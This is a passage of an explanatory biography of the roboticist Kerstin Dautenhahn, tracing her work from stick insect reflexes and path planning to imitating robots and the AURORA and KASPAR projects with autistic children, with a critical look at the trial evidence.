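# Kerstin Dautenhahn: a career from biology at Bielefeld to social robotics at Hertfordshire and Waterloo

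## Who is Kerstin Dautenhahn, and what did she study at Bielefeld?

Kerstin Dautenhahn is a German scientist who trained as a biologist and became one of the early researchers in social robotics. The field studies robots that interact socially with people or other robots, for example through gesture, speech, turn-taking or imitation. She is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where she holds a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair and directs the Social and Intelligent Robotics Research Laboratory (SIRRL). The University of Waterloo's *Kerstin Dautenhahn, Dr. rer. nat* also lists assistive and health technologies and robot-mediated education and therapy among her interests.

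Much of this work belongs to human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots interact and how engineers should design robots for that interaction. HRI partly overlaps with social robotics. Designing the controls of a remotely driven rescue robot is HRI even if the robot has no social behaviour, while studying two robots that imitate each other with no people present is social robotics. Most of Dautenhahn's later projects belong to both fields. In *Socially intelligent robots*, Dautenhahn (2007) argued that robots need social skills in many settings where they have to work with people or other robots.

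Her first field was biological cybernetics, the study of how living things process information and control their movements. Researchers in this field often describe an animal as an engineer would describe a machine, in terms of sensors, feedback and control signals, and then build a model to test the description.

### Posts and dates

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | University of Bielefeld, Department of Biological Cybernetics | Member of the department; doctorate 1993 |
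| 1993–1996 | GMD, the German national research centre for information technology, Sankt Augustin | Researcher in the artificial intelligence laboratory |
| Until end of 1996 | Vrije Universiteit Brussel | Researcher in the artificial intelligence laboratory |
| January 1997–April 2000 | University of Reading, Department of Cybernetics | Lecturer |
| April 2000–2018 | University of Hertfordshire | Principal Lecturer, then Reader, then Research Professor |
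| Since 2018 | University of Waterloo | Professor and research chair |

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Kerstin Dautenhahn*, a biography from about 2009, is the most complete source for the dates up to 2000. It doesn't give a starting date for her post in Brussels, but it places her at GMD until 1996, so her time in Brussels was probably short unless the two posts overlapped.

That biography is out of date on her present position, because it still lists her as a professor at Hertfordshire. So does *Lead researchers for Kaspar*, a University of Hertfordshire page about the team behind KASPAR, the child-sized robot her group built there. The Waterloo profile is more up to date. It lists courses she taught in 2026 and describes her Hertfordshire position as a visiting professorship. Some other biographies still list her as Canada 150 Research Chair, a post she held from 2018 to 2025.

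### The reflexes of a stick insect's leg

Dautenhahn received her diploma in biology from Bielefeld in 1990. For it she studied leg reflexes in stick insects, according to *Future Friendly*, a profile in the popular computing magazine cs4fn. A journal article on the subject, *Coactivation of leg reflexes in the stick insect* (Cruse, Dautenhahn and Schreiner), followed in 1992. Holk Cruse, of Bielefeld's biology faculty, regularly wrote with her in these years, on insects and later on human path planning. H. Schreiner worked at the University of Kaiserslautern.

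If something pushes a standing stick insect down, its legs push back, so each leg acts as a height controller. Most of the joints inside the leg also have control loops of their own. When an outside force bends a joint, the insect's muscles pull against the movement, and physiologists call this response a resistance reflex. Its strength depends on how far the joint has moved and on how fast, which makes the loop what engineers call a proportional-derivative controller:

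restoring torque ≈ −(*a* × displacement + *b* × velocity)

Here torque is turning force, and *a* and *b* set how strongly the joint responds. Earlier experiments had shown that the whole leg also behaves like such a controller. Cruse and his co-authors therefore asked whether the reflex of the whole leg is the sum of the reflexes of its joints, or whether moving several joints at once involves additional mechanisms.

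The first of the three relevant joints connects the body to the coxa, the short first segment of the leg. The second, between the coxa and trochanter, raises and lowers the femur, the long upper segment. The third works like a knee, between the femur and the tibia below it. In the main experiments, at Bielefeld, the researchers fixed an adult female *Carausius morosus* to a foam holder, leaving only the left middle leg free, and attached that leg's foot to a force sensor with sticky wax. Starting with the knee at a right angle, they moved the foot up or down, relative to the insect's body, by 1, 3 or 5 millimetres and recorded how much the force changed.

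All three joints contribute to the force at the foot, so the team next had to separate their contributions. The torque at a joint equals the force multiplied by the distance between the joint and the line along which the force acts. The team measured forces in 19 animals. In 11 of them it also measured the positions of the leg segments at each step and used these to work out the three torques by geometrical construction. The researchers then moved the joints one at a time. They immobilised the neighbouring parts, in some cases with dental wax, and swung the measuring device in a circle around the joint under study. They tested the knee in 11 animals, the coxa-trochanter joint in six and the joint at the body in five.

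The reflexes were hard to compare because their strength changes with the animal's internal state. Average forces in the whole-leg experiments ranged from 4.2 to 33 millinewtons, about an eightfold difference, and the knee reflex varied far more when the researchers moved that joint alone. They therefore rescaled each animal's values to a common mean before comparing them. As a result, the study can show whether the response curves have the same shape, but it cannot compare their absolute strength.

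In 18 of the 19 animals, the force at the foot pointed in about the same direction regardless of its strength. If the joints had changed their strength independently, the direction would have shifted too. Cruse and colleagues concluded that the insect strengthens or weakens the reflexes of all the leg's joints together.

The simple sum was a good approximation. For steps of up to 3 millimetres in either direction, the leg behaved much as if each joint's reflex worked on its own, with two exceptions.

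The first concerned the levator, the muscle that lifts the leg at the coxa-trochanter joint. When the researchers moved this joint alone, it resisted movement in one direction about five times as strongly as in the other. The difference disappeared when they moved the whole leg, apparently because the levator was working harder. This made the leg's response to small disturbances more nearly linear, so doubling the displacement roughly doubled the force, whether upwards or downwards.

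The second exception was that some torques were smaller with the foot 5 millimetres from its starting point than at 3 millimetres, whereas they kept growing when a joint moved by itself. The muscle that straightens the knee weakened when the foot was far up, and the levator weakened when it was far down. (The article's abstract reverses these two directions, but the results and discussion both match the version given here.) The drop was not statistically significant, but the torque was significantly lower than it would have been if it had kept rising as in the single-joint tests. An older series with 16 animals at Kaiserslautern had given much the same result. The upward or downward force on the foot, which holds the body up, still increased as the foot moved farther, but more slowly near the limits.

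The authors considered two other explanations for the weakening. The reflex is sensitive to speed, and a joint's angular speed differs slightly when the whole leg moves, but the weakening was still there four minutes after the movement had ended. For the levator, they had gripped the femur in one experiment and the foot in the other, so they tested two more animals and found that this made no difference.

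They also withdrew a claim that Dautenhahn and Cruse had made in a 1990 conference abstract, subtitled "is the whole more than the sum of its parts?". The abstract had reported that a reflex could change its sign, which would mean that a joint stopped resisting a movement and began to assist it. The more detailed experiments did not support this. They showed a smaller effect, whose explanation remained open. In cockroaches, stretching the knee excites a muscle that pushes the leg down, so one would expect a weaker levator in the stick insect, not a stronger one. They suggested that either stick insects lack the cockroach's reflex, or the joints in both animals work together to push the foot back against any displacement.

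### How people choose a path

For her doctorate, Dautenhahn turned from insects to people. Her 1993 thesis was titled *Pfadplanung beim Menschen* ("path planning in humans"). She was already working on the topic the year before, when Dautenhahn and Cruse (1992) presented *In search for a human path planning modell* at a neurobiology conference in Göttingen. Path planning means finding a way from a start to a goal around any obstacles between them. Robots also have to do this, whether to cross a room or to guide the gripper on a robot arm.

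Animals solve the same problem every day, usually well enough, so Dautenhahn and Cruse (1994), in *Computer simulations of path generation and path form modification with local rules*, began with experiments on human volunteers. The volunteers had full information, so they did not have to discover the layout as they went. The experiments examined the decision a person makes and the form of the resulting path. Dautenhahn and Cruse then looked for computer methods that would generate paths of roughly the same form.

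They used only methods that run on a grid of cells and follow only local rules. Each cell holds a number and changes it according to the numbers in the cells around it, and all the cells do this at the same time. Shu and Buxton were doing similar work in *A Parallel Path Planning Algorithm for Mobile Robots*, where they set up the search as a grid of communicating cells and ran it on a parallel computer in London.

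The simplest version spreads a wave outwards from the goal. The goal cell holds 0. Every other open cell gets a number one higher than the lowest among its neighbours above, below, left and right. After one round the cells beside the goal hold 1, after two rounds the cells beside those hold 2, and so on until the wave has covered the grid.

*Illustration only; the grid does not come from Dautenhahn's papers.*

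| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **2** | 7 | 6 | wall | 2 | 1 |
| **3** | 8 (start) | 7 | wall | 1 | 0 (goal) |
| **4** | 9 | 8 | wall | 2 | 1 |

A robot can find a path by repeatedly moving to a neighbouring cell with a lower number. From A3, this takes it up and over the wall through C1 and down to the goal in eight moves, and no shorter route exists. A robot that always tried to reduce its straight-line distance to the goal would move to B3 and get stuck against the wall. Following the numbers avoids this because they measure distance along open cells.

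Diffusion uses a different rule on the same kind of grid. The goal works like a source of some substance that seeps through the open cells, and the path climbs towards higher concentrations. In a textbook version the goal keeps the value 1, the walls and the outer edge keep the value 0, and every other cell repeatedly takes the average of its four neighbours:

*u*(cell) = ¼ × (sum of *u* over the four neighbours)

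Once the values settle, each open cell equals the average of its neighbours, so it cannot be higher than all of them. The goal is therefore the only peak, and a climber cannot end up on a false summit. The method's weakness is that the values fall off quickly. In a long corridor one cell wide, the rule above makes the value shrink by a factor of about 3.7 per cell, so after ten cells it is around two millionths of what it was. A computer or a network of nerve cells that cannot distinguish such small values cannot follow them to the goal.

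Dautenhahn and Cruse modified an existing diffusion method by combining it with what they called a relative potential field, which let them influence the path's smoothness while the gradient was still forming. They called the combined method "diffusion in potential fields". Once it had found a path, a faster procedure called Tube-Diffusion could gradually reshape that path. They also studied two wave-spreading methods, one developed from earlier work and one new, that both produce the path with the lowest total cost. In the illustration, every cell has the same cost, so the lowest-cost path is also the shortest.

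Two years later, Kindermann, Cruse and Dautenhahn (1996), in *A fast, three-layer neural network for path finding*, tried to keep the strengths of diffusion and remove its faults. They arranged artificial neurons in three flat layers and connected each neuron only to others nearby in its layer. The output of one layer set the strength of the connections in the next. A nonlinear step in the second layer turned the spreading substance into something like a wave with a definite front, so very small differences in value no longer mattered. This also dealt with a second fault of plain diffusion, that the gradients from several open routes add together and blur one another.

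The network could also keep a path away from obstacles by slowing the wave near them. In the grid above, one route goes up column A and down column E, and another runs close along both sides of the wall. Both take eight moves, so the move count gives no reason to prefer either. If the wave needs two rounds to enter any cell that touches the wall, the first route takes 9 rounds and the second 13, so the path follows the first, at a safer distance from the wall. Kindermann and his co-authors made this margin adjustable for cases where an obstacle's exact position is uncertain.

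The results were modest as an account of human behaviour. Dautenhahn and Cruse described their simulated paths as only "roughly comparable" to those of the volunteers. Kindermann and colleagues found some qualitative similarity between their network's paths and human ones, but also obvious differences. Even a close match would not have shown which mechanism people use, since several quite different rules had produced roughly human-like paths in 1994. The methods are easier to justify as engineering, where a path only has to be safe and short.

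### From models to machines

The path simulations had already tested an idea about living things by building a working model of it. Dautenhahn next did the same with physical machines. According to the cs4fn profile, the stick insects had made her curious about how living things process information and control their bodies, and she wanted to test her understanding by building robots based on animals.

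That explanation is in cs4fn's words. Dautenhahn herself has talked more about people than animals when describing the attraction of robotics. In the abstract of a keynote lecture, *Robots and Us* (2018), she wrote that human-robot interaction had fascinated her because "it requires us to tackle hard problems in many dimensions", including how people perceive robots and relate to them. Her research had begun to turn that way soon after Bielefeld. *Getting to know each other* (1995) was about artificial social intelligence, and its experiments involved robots that imitate.

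## How did she come to work on social robots at GMD, Brussels and Reading?

Dautenhahn went to GMD after finishing her thesis on path planning, and the imitating robots date from her years there. A conference paper, *Trying to imitate*, introduced the robots in Lausanne in September 1994, and *Getting to know each other* explained the reasoning behind them the following year.

### Robots that know one another

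Both papers start from the social intelligence hypothesis, an idea from primate research that primates' intelligence first evolved to solve social problems and was only later applied to other kinds. In *Ants don't have Friends* (1997), Dautenhahn explained why social life might have had this effect. Even when an animal's surroundings are fairly predictable, as gorillas' were before humans intervened, the other members of its group never are. The animal has to keep reassessing them and relearning their places in the group, and that effort could have prepared the way for abstract thinking.

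Dautenhahn suggested that if social life was an important factor in the evolution of primate minds, it might be a general principle of intelligence that doesn't depend on a biological body and so might also hold for machines. This is a large step, because the hypothesis is about natural selection in animals and could be right about monkeys without helping engineers build robots. She also had a practical argument that doesn't depend on the evolutionary one. Robots that become part of human society will have to deal with people and other robots, and they may need social intelligence to do so.

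Many social animals manage without knowing one another. Ants and bees live in what Dautenhahn called anonymous societies, whose members do not recognise each other as individuals. If a beekeeper takes one bee out of a hive, the others do not go looking for it. Primates live in individualised societies. Because they recognise each other, they can form lasting bonds and alliances, learn from particular companions, and have rankings that change over time. (She credited the phrase about ants and friends to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT.)

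Research on groups of robots was mostly modelled on insects. In the early 1990s Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his collaborators experimented with "ant-like" robots that coordinated indirectly, by changing their shared surroundings. Such robots can be very simple, yet a group of them can sort objects or push a box, and it makes no difference which robot does what. Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn (2002) suggest in *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* that treating individuals as interchangeable is not enough for a robot that becomes part of someone's life. It has to treat that person as a distinct individual, while a robot guide in a museum can treat all its visitors alike.

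The robots at GMD were meant to be of the second, primate-like kind. Dautenhahn put them in a hilly landscape, partly so that she could concentrate on how they interacted. The slopes made the environment complex enough for meaningful behaviour, but there were no obstacles to avoid or objects to handle. The robots communicated by synchronising and matching their movements. She arranged the scenario so that a robot needed this relationship to "survive", much as partners in a symbiosis need each other. Through these encounters, each robot was supposed to gain experience of the others, learn to recognise them, and form something like personal relationships.

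Imitation was the starting point because it requires a robot to relate another body to its own. The 1995 article proposed studying how robots could, through imitation, collect and use "body images", roughly their internal records of bodies and how they move.

The paper proposed a line of research and described a set-up for pursuing it. Its abstract doesn't report whether the robots came to recognise one another. Matching a partner's movements is a much smaller achievement than knowing who the partner is, and two robots that meet only each other have no need to tell individuals apart. The cs4fn profile later called the small robots on their hills the "humble beginning" of her work in robotics, which seems accurate.

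### Learning words by following

Dautenhahn moved to Brussels and then, in 1997, to the cybernetics department at Reading. She used hills again in experiments with Aude Billard, a roboticist then at the University of Edinburgh. This time the robots were to learn a small vocabulary from each other.

A robot that hears a new word must work out which of its many sensor readings the word refers to. It could count which readings most often accompany the word, but counting cannot separate the words for things it always sees together, such as eyes and a face. Human adults help a child by pointing or looking at the thing they mean. In *Experiments in Learning by Imitation*, Billard and Dautenhahn (1999) provided part of this help through movement alone.

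Their teacher and learner robots carried lights, and each steered towards the other's light. If the learner fell behind, the teacher waited. As they travelled, the teacher sent out radio signals that served as words for what its sensors registered, such as one for climbing when it was going up a hill. The learner, close behind on much the same slope, got a similar reading from its own tilt sensor and strengthened the link between that reading and the signal. Chance pairings occurred less often, so their links gradually became weaker than the correct ones. In this way a robot learned to distinguish level ground, going up and going down. In other tests a human instructor took the teacher's place and taught a robot words for boxes and coloured patches, which showed that teacher and learner don't need the same body or the same senses.

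Billard and Dautenhahn never had more than two physical robots, so they used a simulation to test whether the method would work in a group. One simulated robot started with the whole vocabulary and the other eight with none of it. The words described coloured patches on the ground and their position relative to a home point. A learner that had met the same pairing often enough became a teacher. It could therefore pass on mistakes, but it kept learning and could correct them later.

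They also ran the simulation without following, and found that robots that followed each other learned faster and better. The robots had to follow each other to learn words about their own movement, such as distance and orientation, but following only sped up their learning of colour words. The difference makes sense, because two robots can see the same red patch from different places but will share a distance and a heading only if they travel together. In a further simulation, all nine robots began with a vocabulary of 31 words: nine for colours, 14 for distances and eight for angles. They used these to tell each other where the patches were, and each learned the locations sooner than it would have by exploring alone.

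"Imitation" is a loose term for what these robots did. Many animal researchers reserve the word for copying something new, and these robots followed because their designers had built following in. Billard and Dautenhahn acknowledged this, describing their subject as learning by imitation rather than learning to imitate, and also acknowledged that simulations are not the same as physical experiments. They did show that a very simple social behaviour can produce some of the results that other researchers were attributing to more elaborate mental processes.

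In *Studying robot social cognition within a developmental psychology framework* (1999), Dautenhahn and Billard connected the experiments with an old disagreement about how children's thinking develops. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget saw the child as a solitary thinker who works out the world by acting on it. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that thinking develops within society, through dealings with other people. A robot that learns words by keeping close to a teacher fits Vygotsky's view better.

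### A strict definition of a social robot

Dautenhahn and Billard also proposed a definition of social robots, which Fong and colleagues later quoted in full. It sets several conditions:

- A social robot is an embodied agent. It has to act in the world through a body.
- It belongs to a heterogeneous group, "a society of robots or humans", so its companions may be quite unlike it.
- The members can recognise each other and interact socially. This excludes robots modelled on ants.
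- They have histories, in the sense that they perceive and interpret the world in terms of their own experience. Two robots with identical parts could therefore respond differently to the same event.
- They communicate explicitly and learn from each other. A radio signal that stands for "uphill" would count, but a trail that others happen to follow would not.

Together, these conditions are very demanding. The robots on the hills communicated and learned, but the experiments did not test whether one robot could recognise another in a group. The definition is more a goal than a description of the robots of the time. Fong and colleagues used a looser category, "socially interactive robots", which covers any robot for which social interaction plays a key role.

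### Designing agents for people

At Reading, Dautenhahn widened the question from robots to "agents", a term that includes software acting on a user's behalf. The University of Groningen's *Kerstin Dautenhahn* lists her 1998 article on the subject, *The Art of Designing Socially Intelligent Agents*. *Ants don't have Friends*, from 1997, gives the core of the argument in a few pages.

She wrote there that software agents and robots can organise their own societies in any way and need not seem natural to each other. But when they work with people, they have to behave in ways that people find acceptable and comfortable, so they have to be "a bit like us". The designer therefore has to start from how people understand one another.

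Dautenhahn's account of this emphasized stories. Drawing on the psychologists Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, she argued that people remember by making and remaking stories about themselves and others, and that they interpret new experiences through old ones. She used the term "autobiographic agent" for a being that keeps reconstructing its own history in this way as it lives. The idea reappears in the word "histories" in the definition.

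Dautenhahn doubted that reasoning about other people's beliefs and wishes was enough for social understanding. She cited the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients with damage to particular areas of the brain. They could still reason and still knew the rules of social life, but they made decisions that harmed themselves and seemed indifferent to the outcome. She concluded that reasoning needs a living body for which the outcome matters. In her view, understanding another person combines bodily empathy with the ability to place that person's behaviour in a life story.

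If this is right, it is a problem for her own programme, because a robot has no life at stake in the way Damasio's patients did. It also does not follow that a useful robot must understand people as they understand each other. Fong and colleagues, including Dautenhahn, later described a second way of building social robots, in which the designer only makes the robot seem socially competent. They noted that this may be enough for short encounters, and that robots with real empathy and understanding remained "a distant goal". Dautenhahn's next project relied on a robot without real empathy or understanding.

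### AURORA and the mobile robot

AURORA began at Reading in 1998. The name stands for "Autonomous Robotic platform as a Remedial tool for children with Autism", and Dautenhahn's main colleague in the early work was Iain Werry, also of the cybernetics department. Sylvia Weir and Ricky Emanuel had described an earlier case in 1976, in which an autistic boy used buttons to control a "turtle", a small floor robot. The turtle only carried out commands, whereas Dautenhahn and Werry wanted a robot that would respond to the child by itself.

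They had several reasons for expecting a simple robot to suit autistic children. Other people's social behaviour can seem confusing and unpredictable to an autistic child, and therefore threatening. A machine that follows simple rules needs less interpretation. It also communicates through only a few channels, so a child who concentrates on details is less likely to miss something important. It can repeat an action without tiring, and it does not look like a teacher. Unlike a program on a screen, a robot is something a child can touch, chase or lie beside on the floor.

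The researchers didn't want the robot to be completely predictable, however. Dautenhahn, Werry and colleagues (2003) explained in *Towards Adaptive Autonomous Robots in Autism Therapy* that complete predictability might strengthen the repetitive habits that many autistic children already have. The robot was supposed to be a little less predictable than an ordinary toy but much more predictable than a person.

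The robot they used, Labo-1, looked like a sturdy, flat-topped buggy. It was 38 centimetres long, weighed 6.5 kilograms and had a top speed of 40 centimetres a second. Eight infrared sensors kept it from bumping into things, and a heat sensor let it find and follow a person. The children kept inspecting small loose wires that the adults had hardly noticed, or trying to pull them out, so the team had to remove them.

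*Applying Mobile Robot Technology to the Rehabilitation of Autistic Children* (Werry and Dautenhahn, 1999) reported the first trials, with five children from Radlett Lodge School in Hertfordshire. Each child played with the robot alone, with a teacher in the room who ended the session when the child got tired or lost interest. None of the children was afraid. They laughed, talked to the robot, and moved away from it to see whether it would follow. Three sessions lasted about four minutes and two about fourteen.

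The trials involved only five children and had nothing to compare the robot with, so they could show only that the idea was feasible. *Roles and functions of robots in human society* (2003), Dautenhahn's later summary, is a little more favourable than the original report. It says this first phase showed that the children were motivated to play for ten minutes or longer, which is hard to reconcile with three sessions of four minutes unless the phase included further sessions.

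### The robot against a toy truck

The next trials added a comparison with a toy truck of about the same size and shape as the robot. Werry, Dautenhahn and Harwin reported the results in two short papers, *Evaluating the Response of Children with Autism to a Robot* and *Investigating a Robot as a Therapy Partner for Children with Autism*, which appeared after Dautenhahn had moved to Hertfordshire. Four boys aged seven to eleven played with the robot and the truck. The plan was four minutes with one, two minutes with both while the robot was switched off, and four minutes with the other, but a teacher could change the schedule if a boy became bored or upset. The researchers then noted, second by second, what each boy was doing in the video.

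| | Seconds with robot / truck | Touching or operating robot / truck | Looking at robot / truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | 452 / 246 | 69% / 57% | 82% / 40% |
| Child B | 360 / 360 | 42% / 61% | 61% / 72% |
| Child C | 435 / 134 | 84% / 3% | 93% / 14% |
| Child D | 363 / 300 | 19% / 57% | 54% / 60% |

Werry and colleagues concluded that the boys paid attention to the robot for longer than to the truck. But only Children A and C looked at the robot for a larger share of the time. B and D looked at the truck for a larger share, and the percentages for contact split the same way. In seconds, three of the four looked at the robot for longer, though for Child D the difference was only about 15 seconds and arose because he had more time with it. Child C had the largest difference in seconds, and his turn with the truck ended early because he was plainly bored.

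Contact is also a doubtful measure of play with a robot that reacts at a distance. One boy, apparently Child D, let the robot come close and then stepped back so that it would follow. When he reached the wall, he took small steps forward to make it retreat. Once, when it turned too far and lost him, he stepped sideways into its view. He spent most of his time with the truck simply lifting it, which counted as contact.

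A larger phase followed with 18 children, and according to Dautenhahn most showed more interest in the robot than in a non-interactive toy. She and her colleagues described the difference in gaze and attention as significant. *A quantitative technique for analysing robot-human interactions*, which presented the method and results on eye gaze, also found clear differences among the children. Because the toy did nothing by itself, the comparison can't show whether the robot's appeal came from its responses to the child, its movement or its novelty.

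Three pairs of children then played with the robot together. In one pair, a boy called Spencer tried to make it back away but held his hand in front of the heat sensor, so it came towards him. An experimenter showed him that he had to hold his hand lower. About a minute after he succeeded, he explained the trick to his classmate Adam. Other pairs competed for the robot or kept each other away from it. The children were as sociable in these sessions as they were in class, which suggests that the trials captured their ordinary behaviour but not that the robot had changed it.

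None of these trials tested whether a child's social skills with other people improved afterwards. Dautenhahn and her colleagues recognised that this was important, because autistic children often have trouble using a new skill outside the setting where they learned it. Her group studied this question at Hertfordshire with other robots, including KASPAR.

### Was she a founder of social robotics?

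The University of Waterloo has called Dautenhahn one of the founders of social robotics, but robots were reacting to each other long before her work. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which carried lamps and steered towards light, so they seemed to dance around each other. The tortoises could not recognise each other, and neither could the ant-like robots of the early 1990s.

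Her claim is stronger for robots that form individual relationships. In 1994, *Trying to imitate* listed "social robots" among its keywords and stated the aim of robots that know each other personally. Gillian Hayes and John Demiris at Edinburgh presented a robot that learned by imitation in the same year, so she was not alone in working on imitation. Fong and colleagues use her robots as an early example of "individual" social robots, but she is one of the three authors, so this is not independent support.

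The best-known early social robot is Kismet, a robotic head with large blue eyes and a mobile face that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s. Dautenhahn's first papers are a few years older, but her robots on the hills interacted with each other, while Breazeal designed Kismet to interact face to face with people. Many of them responded to it much as they would to an infant. Dautenhahn's own work with robots and children started with AURORA in 1998, at about the same time as Kismet. The dates therefore support calling Dautenhahn "one of the founders", though Breazeal has at least as good a claim to the part of the field that concerns robots and people.

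The two women's robots of the late 1990s, Labo-1 and Kismet, did not meet the definition that Dautenhahn and Billard had proposed. Labo-1 followed any warm body but did not remember the ones it had followed, and Dautenhahn pointed out in 2003 that Kismet did not learn about or adapt to particular users.

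## What did she and her group do at the University of Hertfordshire?

Dautenhahn came to Hertfordshire as a principal lecturer in April 2000 and rose to reader and then research professor. In her first year there, she helped found the Adaptive Systems Research Group, which she coordinated until she left for Canada in 2018. The group continued AURORA, her project on robots as play partners for autistic children, and also began studying how a robot should behave in someone's home. She told cs4fn that computer scientists, engineers and psychologists worked together in the group every day.

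Chrystopher Nehaniv, a mathematician and computer scientist, worked with her on imitation, especially between bodies that are built differently. Ben Robins carried out much of the work with autistic children. Michael Walters wrote his doctoral thesis (Walters, 2008) on the distances people like to keep from a robot. Kheng Lee Koay tested ways of measuring people's comfort around robots. In *Social Roles and Baseline Proxemic Preferences for a Domestic Service Robot* (2014), he, Dag Sverre Syrdal and colleagues examined how a robot should approach someone to hand over an object. Syrdal was interested in differences between people. For *A personalized robot companion?* (2007), he and his colleagues had a robot approach 33 volunteers to see whether such differences affected the distance they preferred.

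Dautenhahn was also a founding editor of *Interaction Studies*, a journal about social behaviour and communication in living and artificial systems. She later edited it with Angelo Cangelosi of the University of Manchester, according to an earlier University of Waterloo biography.

Her survey of the field with Terrence Fong and Illah Nourbakhsh, two roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, appeared as a long report in 2002 and a shorter journal article in 2003. Fong and colleagues listed seven "human social" characteristics that social robots may have: expressing or perceiving emotions, holding a conversation, forming models of others, keeping up relationships, using cues such as gaze and gesture, showing a distinct personality, and learning social skills. They also identified an assumption behind most of this work, that people prefer to deal with machines as they deal with each other.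 The experiments at Hertfordshire only partly supported that assumption.

### Why KASPAR has a simple face

The group built KASPAR in 2005. The name stands for "Kinesics and Synchronization in Personal Assistant Robotics". Kinesics is the study of body movement as communication. *KASPAR* (Dautenhahn, Nehaniv and colleagues, 2009) describes the design in detail. The group had at most 1,500 euros for materials, so they started with a shop-window dummy of a girl of about two and replaced its head, neck and arms. The face is a silicone rubber mask from a dummy used to practise child resuscitation. Small motors made for radio-controlled models move the joints. KASPAR sits on a table, cannot walk and has no moving fingers.

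The design of the face drew partly on comics. The cartoonist Scott McCloud had argued that the fewer details a drawn face has, the more people it can represent, so readers identify more easily with Charlie Brown than with Marilyn Monroe. The designers also borrowed from Japanese Noh theatre, where a rigid mask seems to change expression when the actor tilts his head. A robot with a mobile neck might therefore need very few motors in its face. A simple face also let researchers study the effect of one cue in experiments, such as a smile or a blink, with less interference from others.

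They also wanted to avoid the "uncanny valley". The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people accept robots more readily as the robots become more human-like, but find them disturbing when they are almost human. Dautenhahn and her co-authors pointed out that little evidence supported this idea, but they still chose a mask that did not look unnerving when motionless. cs4fn described KASPAR as "very lifelike", but the designers did not quite intend this, and they left its neck and wrists bare so that people could see the cables and metal.

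KASPAR was designed as a playmate rather than an infant to look after, so its makers did not give it the exaggerated features of Breazeal's Kismet. KASPAR could also run from a laptop and be taken to schools, whereas Kismet needed more than ten networked computers.

One advantage of the mask's rubber is that it also pulls slightly around the eyes when the mouth moves, as skin does when a person smiles sincerely. In an online survey of 51 people, respondents found the smile more appealing when it took about two seconds to form than when it appeared suddenly.

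### KASPAR and autistic children

A hidden experimenter could control the robot from a laptop, or it could run by itself. In one game, it ran by itself, listening to a person's drumming and then trying to repeat the rhythm on a toy drum. In the work with autistic children, someone in the room usually controlled it with a wireless keypad. Each key set off a whole movement and had a sticker with a simple drawing, such as a hand for waving.

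The researchers often gave this keypad to the children. One child would make KASPAR move, another would imitate the robot, and then they would swap. Some of the children always wanted to be in charge, and they practised taking turns by giving up the keypad. Others usually just followed instructions, and using the keypad gave them a chance to start something themselves.

Dautenhahn and her colleagues thought that KASPAR's plain face helped because, like the simplicity of AURORA's first robot, it gave a child less to interpret. In one of their case examples, Liam, a boy with severe autism, did not start interactions with anyone at school. After playing with KASPAR weekly for several weeks, he began to share his interest in the robot with his teacher. Once, after examining KASPAR's eyes closely, he turned and explored her face in a similar way. In another example, a teenager who could not tolerate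 other children, and was sometimes violent, handled KASPAR gently and attended to it for about 15 minutes. At first he refused to share it, but his therapist gradually got him to take turns and play imitation games with her.

These were selected stories with no comparison group. They don't show how much of the effect came from the robot and how much from the adults, who gave the children a good deal of attention and took part in the games.

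### Did the children benefit?

Critics of this research objected that the samples were small and that nobody had shown a lasting benefit. The Hertfordshire researchers responded by testing whether a randomised controlled trial was possible. *Feasibility study of a randomised controlled trial* (Mengoni, Irvine and colleagues, 2017), which Dautenhahn and Robins co-authored, set out the plan. Irvine, Mengoni and colleagues presented the results at an autism congress in 2019, in *Study to investigate the effectiveness of using a humanoid robot (Kaspar)*.

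They recruited recently diagnosed children aged five to ten, with an IQ of at least 70, through one local health service. After two sessions to get used to the setting, each child had six therapy sessions of up to 20 minutes, with games that involved imitation, taking turns and attending to the same thing as someone else. They randomly assigned 19 of the 38 children to play with a therapist and KASPAR, and the other 19 to play with a therapist alone. At the last check, 22 weeks after the start, 31 families were still taking part.

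The trial met all the targets the team had set for judging whether a larger trial was practical. Families completed 96% of the questionnaires, and 18% of the children withdrew from the sessions, well under the limit of 35%. The withdrawal rate was higher with KASPAR, at 26% compared with 10% in the other group. One child was anxious about the robot and another found the sessions boring. Parents and clinicians said the games needed to be harder for older and more able children.

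The trial provides little evidence on whether KASPAR helped. The team required only one of several measures to show a difference between the groups with an 80% confidence interval that excluded zero, a looser standard than the usual 95%. Problem behaviours met it at 22 weeks, but with several measures, one could easily do so by chance. According to the trial's register entry, ISRCTN's *Feasibility study of an randomised controlled trial* (2017), parents answered the questionnaires about their child's behaviour and could watch the familiarisation sessions through a one-way mirror. They could therefore know which treatment their child was getting, and this may have influenced their answers. Irvine and colleagues concluded that a definitive trial was possible, but did not conclude that KASPAR had worked better than a therapist.

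Four members of that team later joined other researchers in reviewing the whole field. *The use of social robots with children and young people* (Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues, 2022) found 40 studies with an average of ten autistic participants, so the complaint about small samples was fair. Across seven randomised trials combined, robots improved social functioning by about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small to medium effect. Younger children gained more. Most of the randomised trials used NAO, a commercial humanoid robot, and the review excluded feasibility trials, so its result isn't evidence about KASPAR specifically.

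Later evidence is mixed. Daniel David and others published two trials in *Science Robotics* in 2025, one with 69 children and one with 63. EMJ's *Robot-Based Therapy for Autism Shows Promise* reported that the children did as well with robots as with standard treatment, and that in the first trial they were more engaged with the robots. A meta-analysis from June 2026, *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, pooled five trials with 151 autistic children. Its estimate for social and communication skills favoured robots, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include harm (*g* = 0.45, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.42).

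On current evidence, robots can probably match a therapist's results over a few weeks, but it has not been shown that they do better than therapists or that the benefit lasts. Matching a therapist would still be valuable if a robot made treatment cheaper or easier to get. KASPAR's trial did not test whether it would, because a therapist was present in both groups. Robins and others at Hertfordshire have continued to work with KASPAR, most recently with researchers in Malaysia on *An Exploratory Study on Humanoid Robot KASPAR in Supporting Social Skills*.

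### How close may a robot come?

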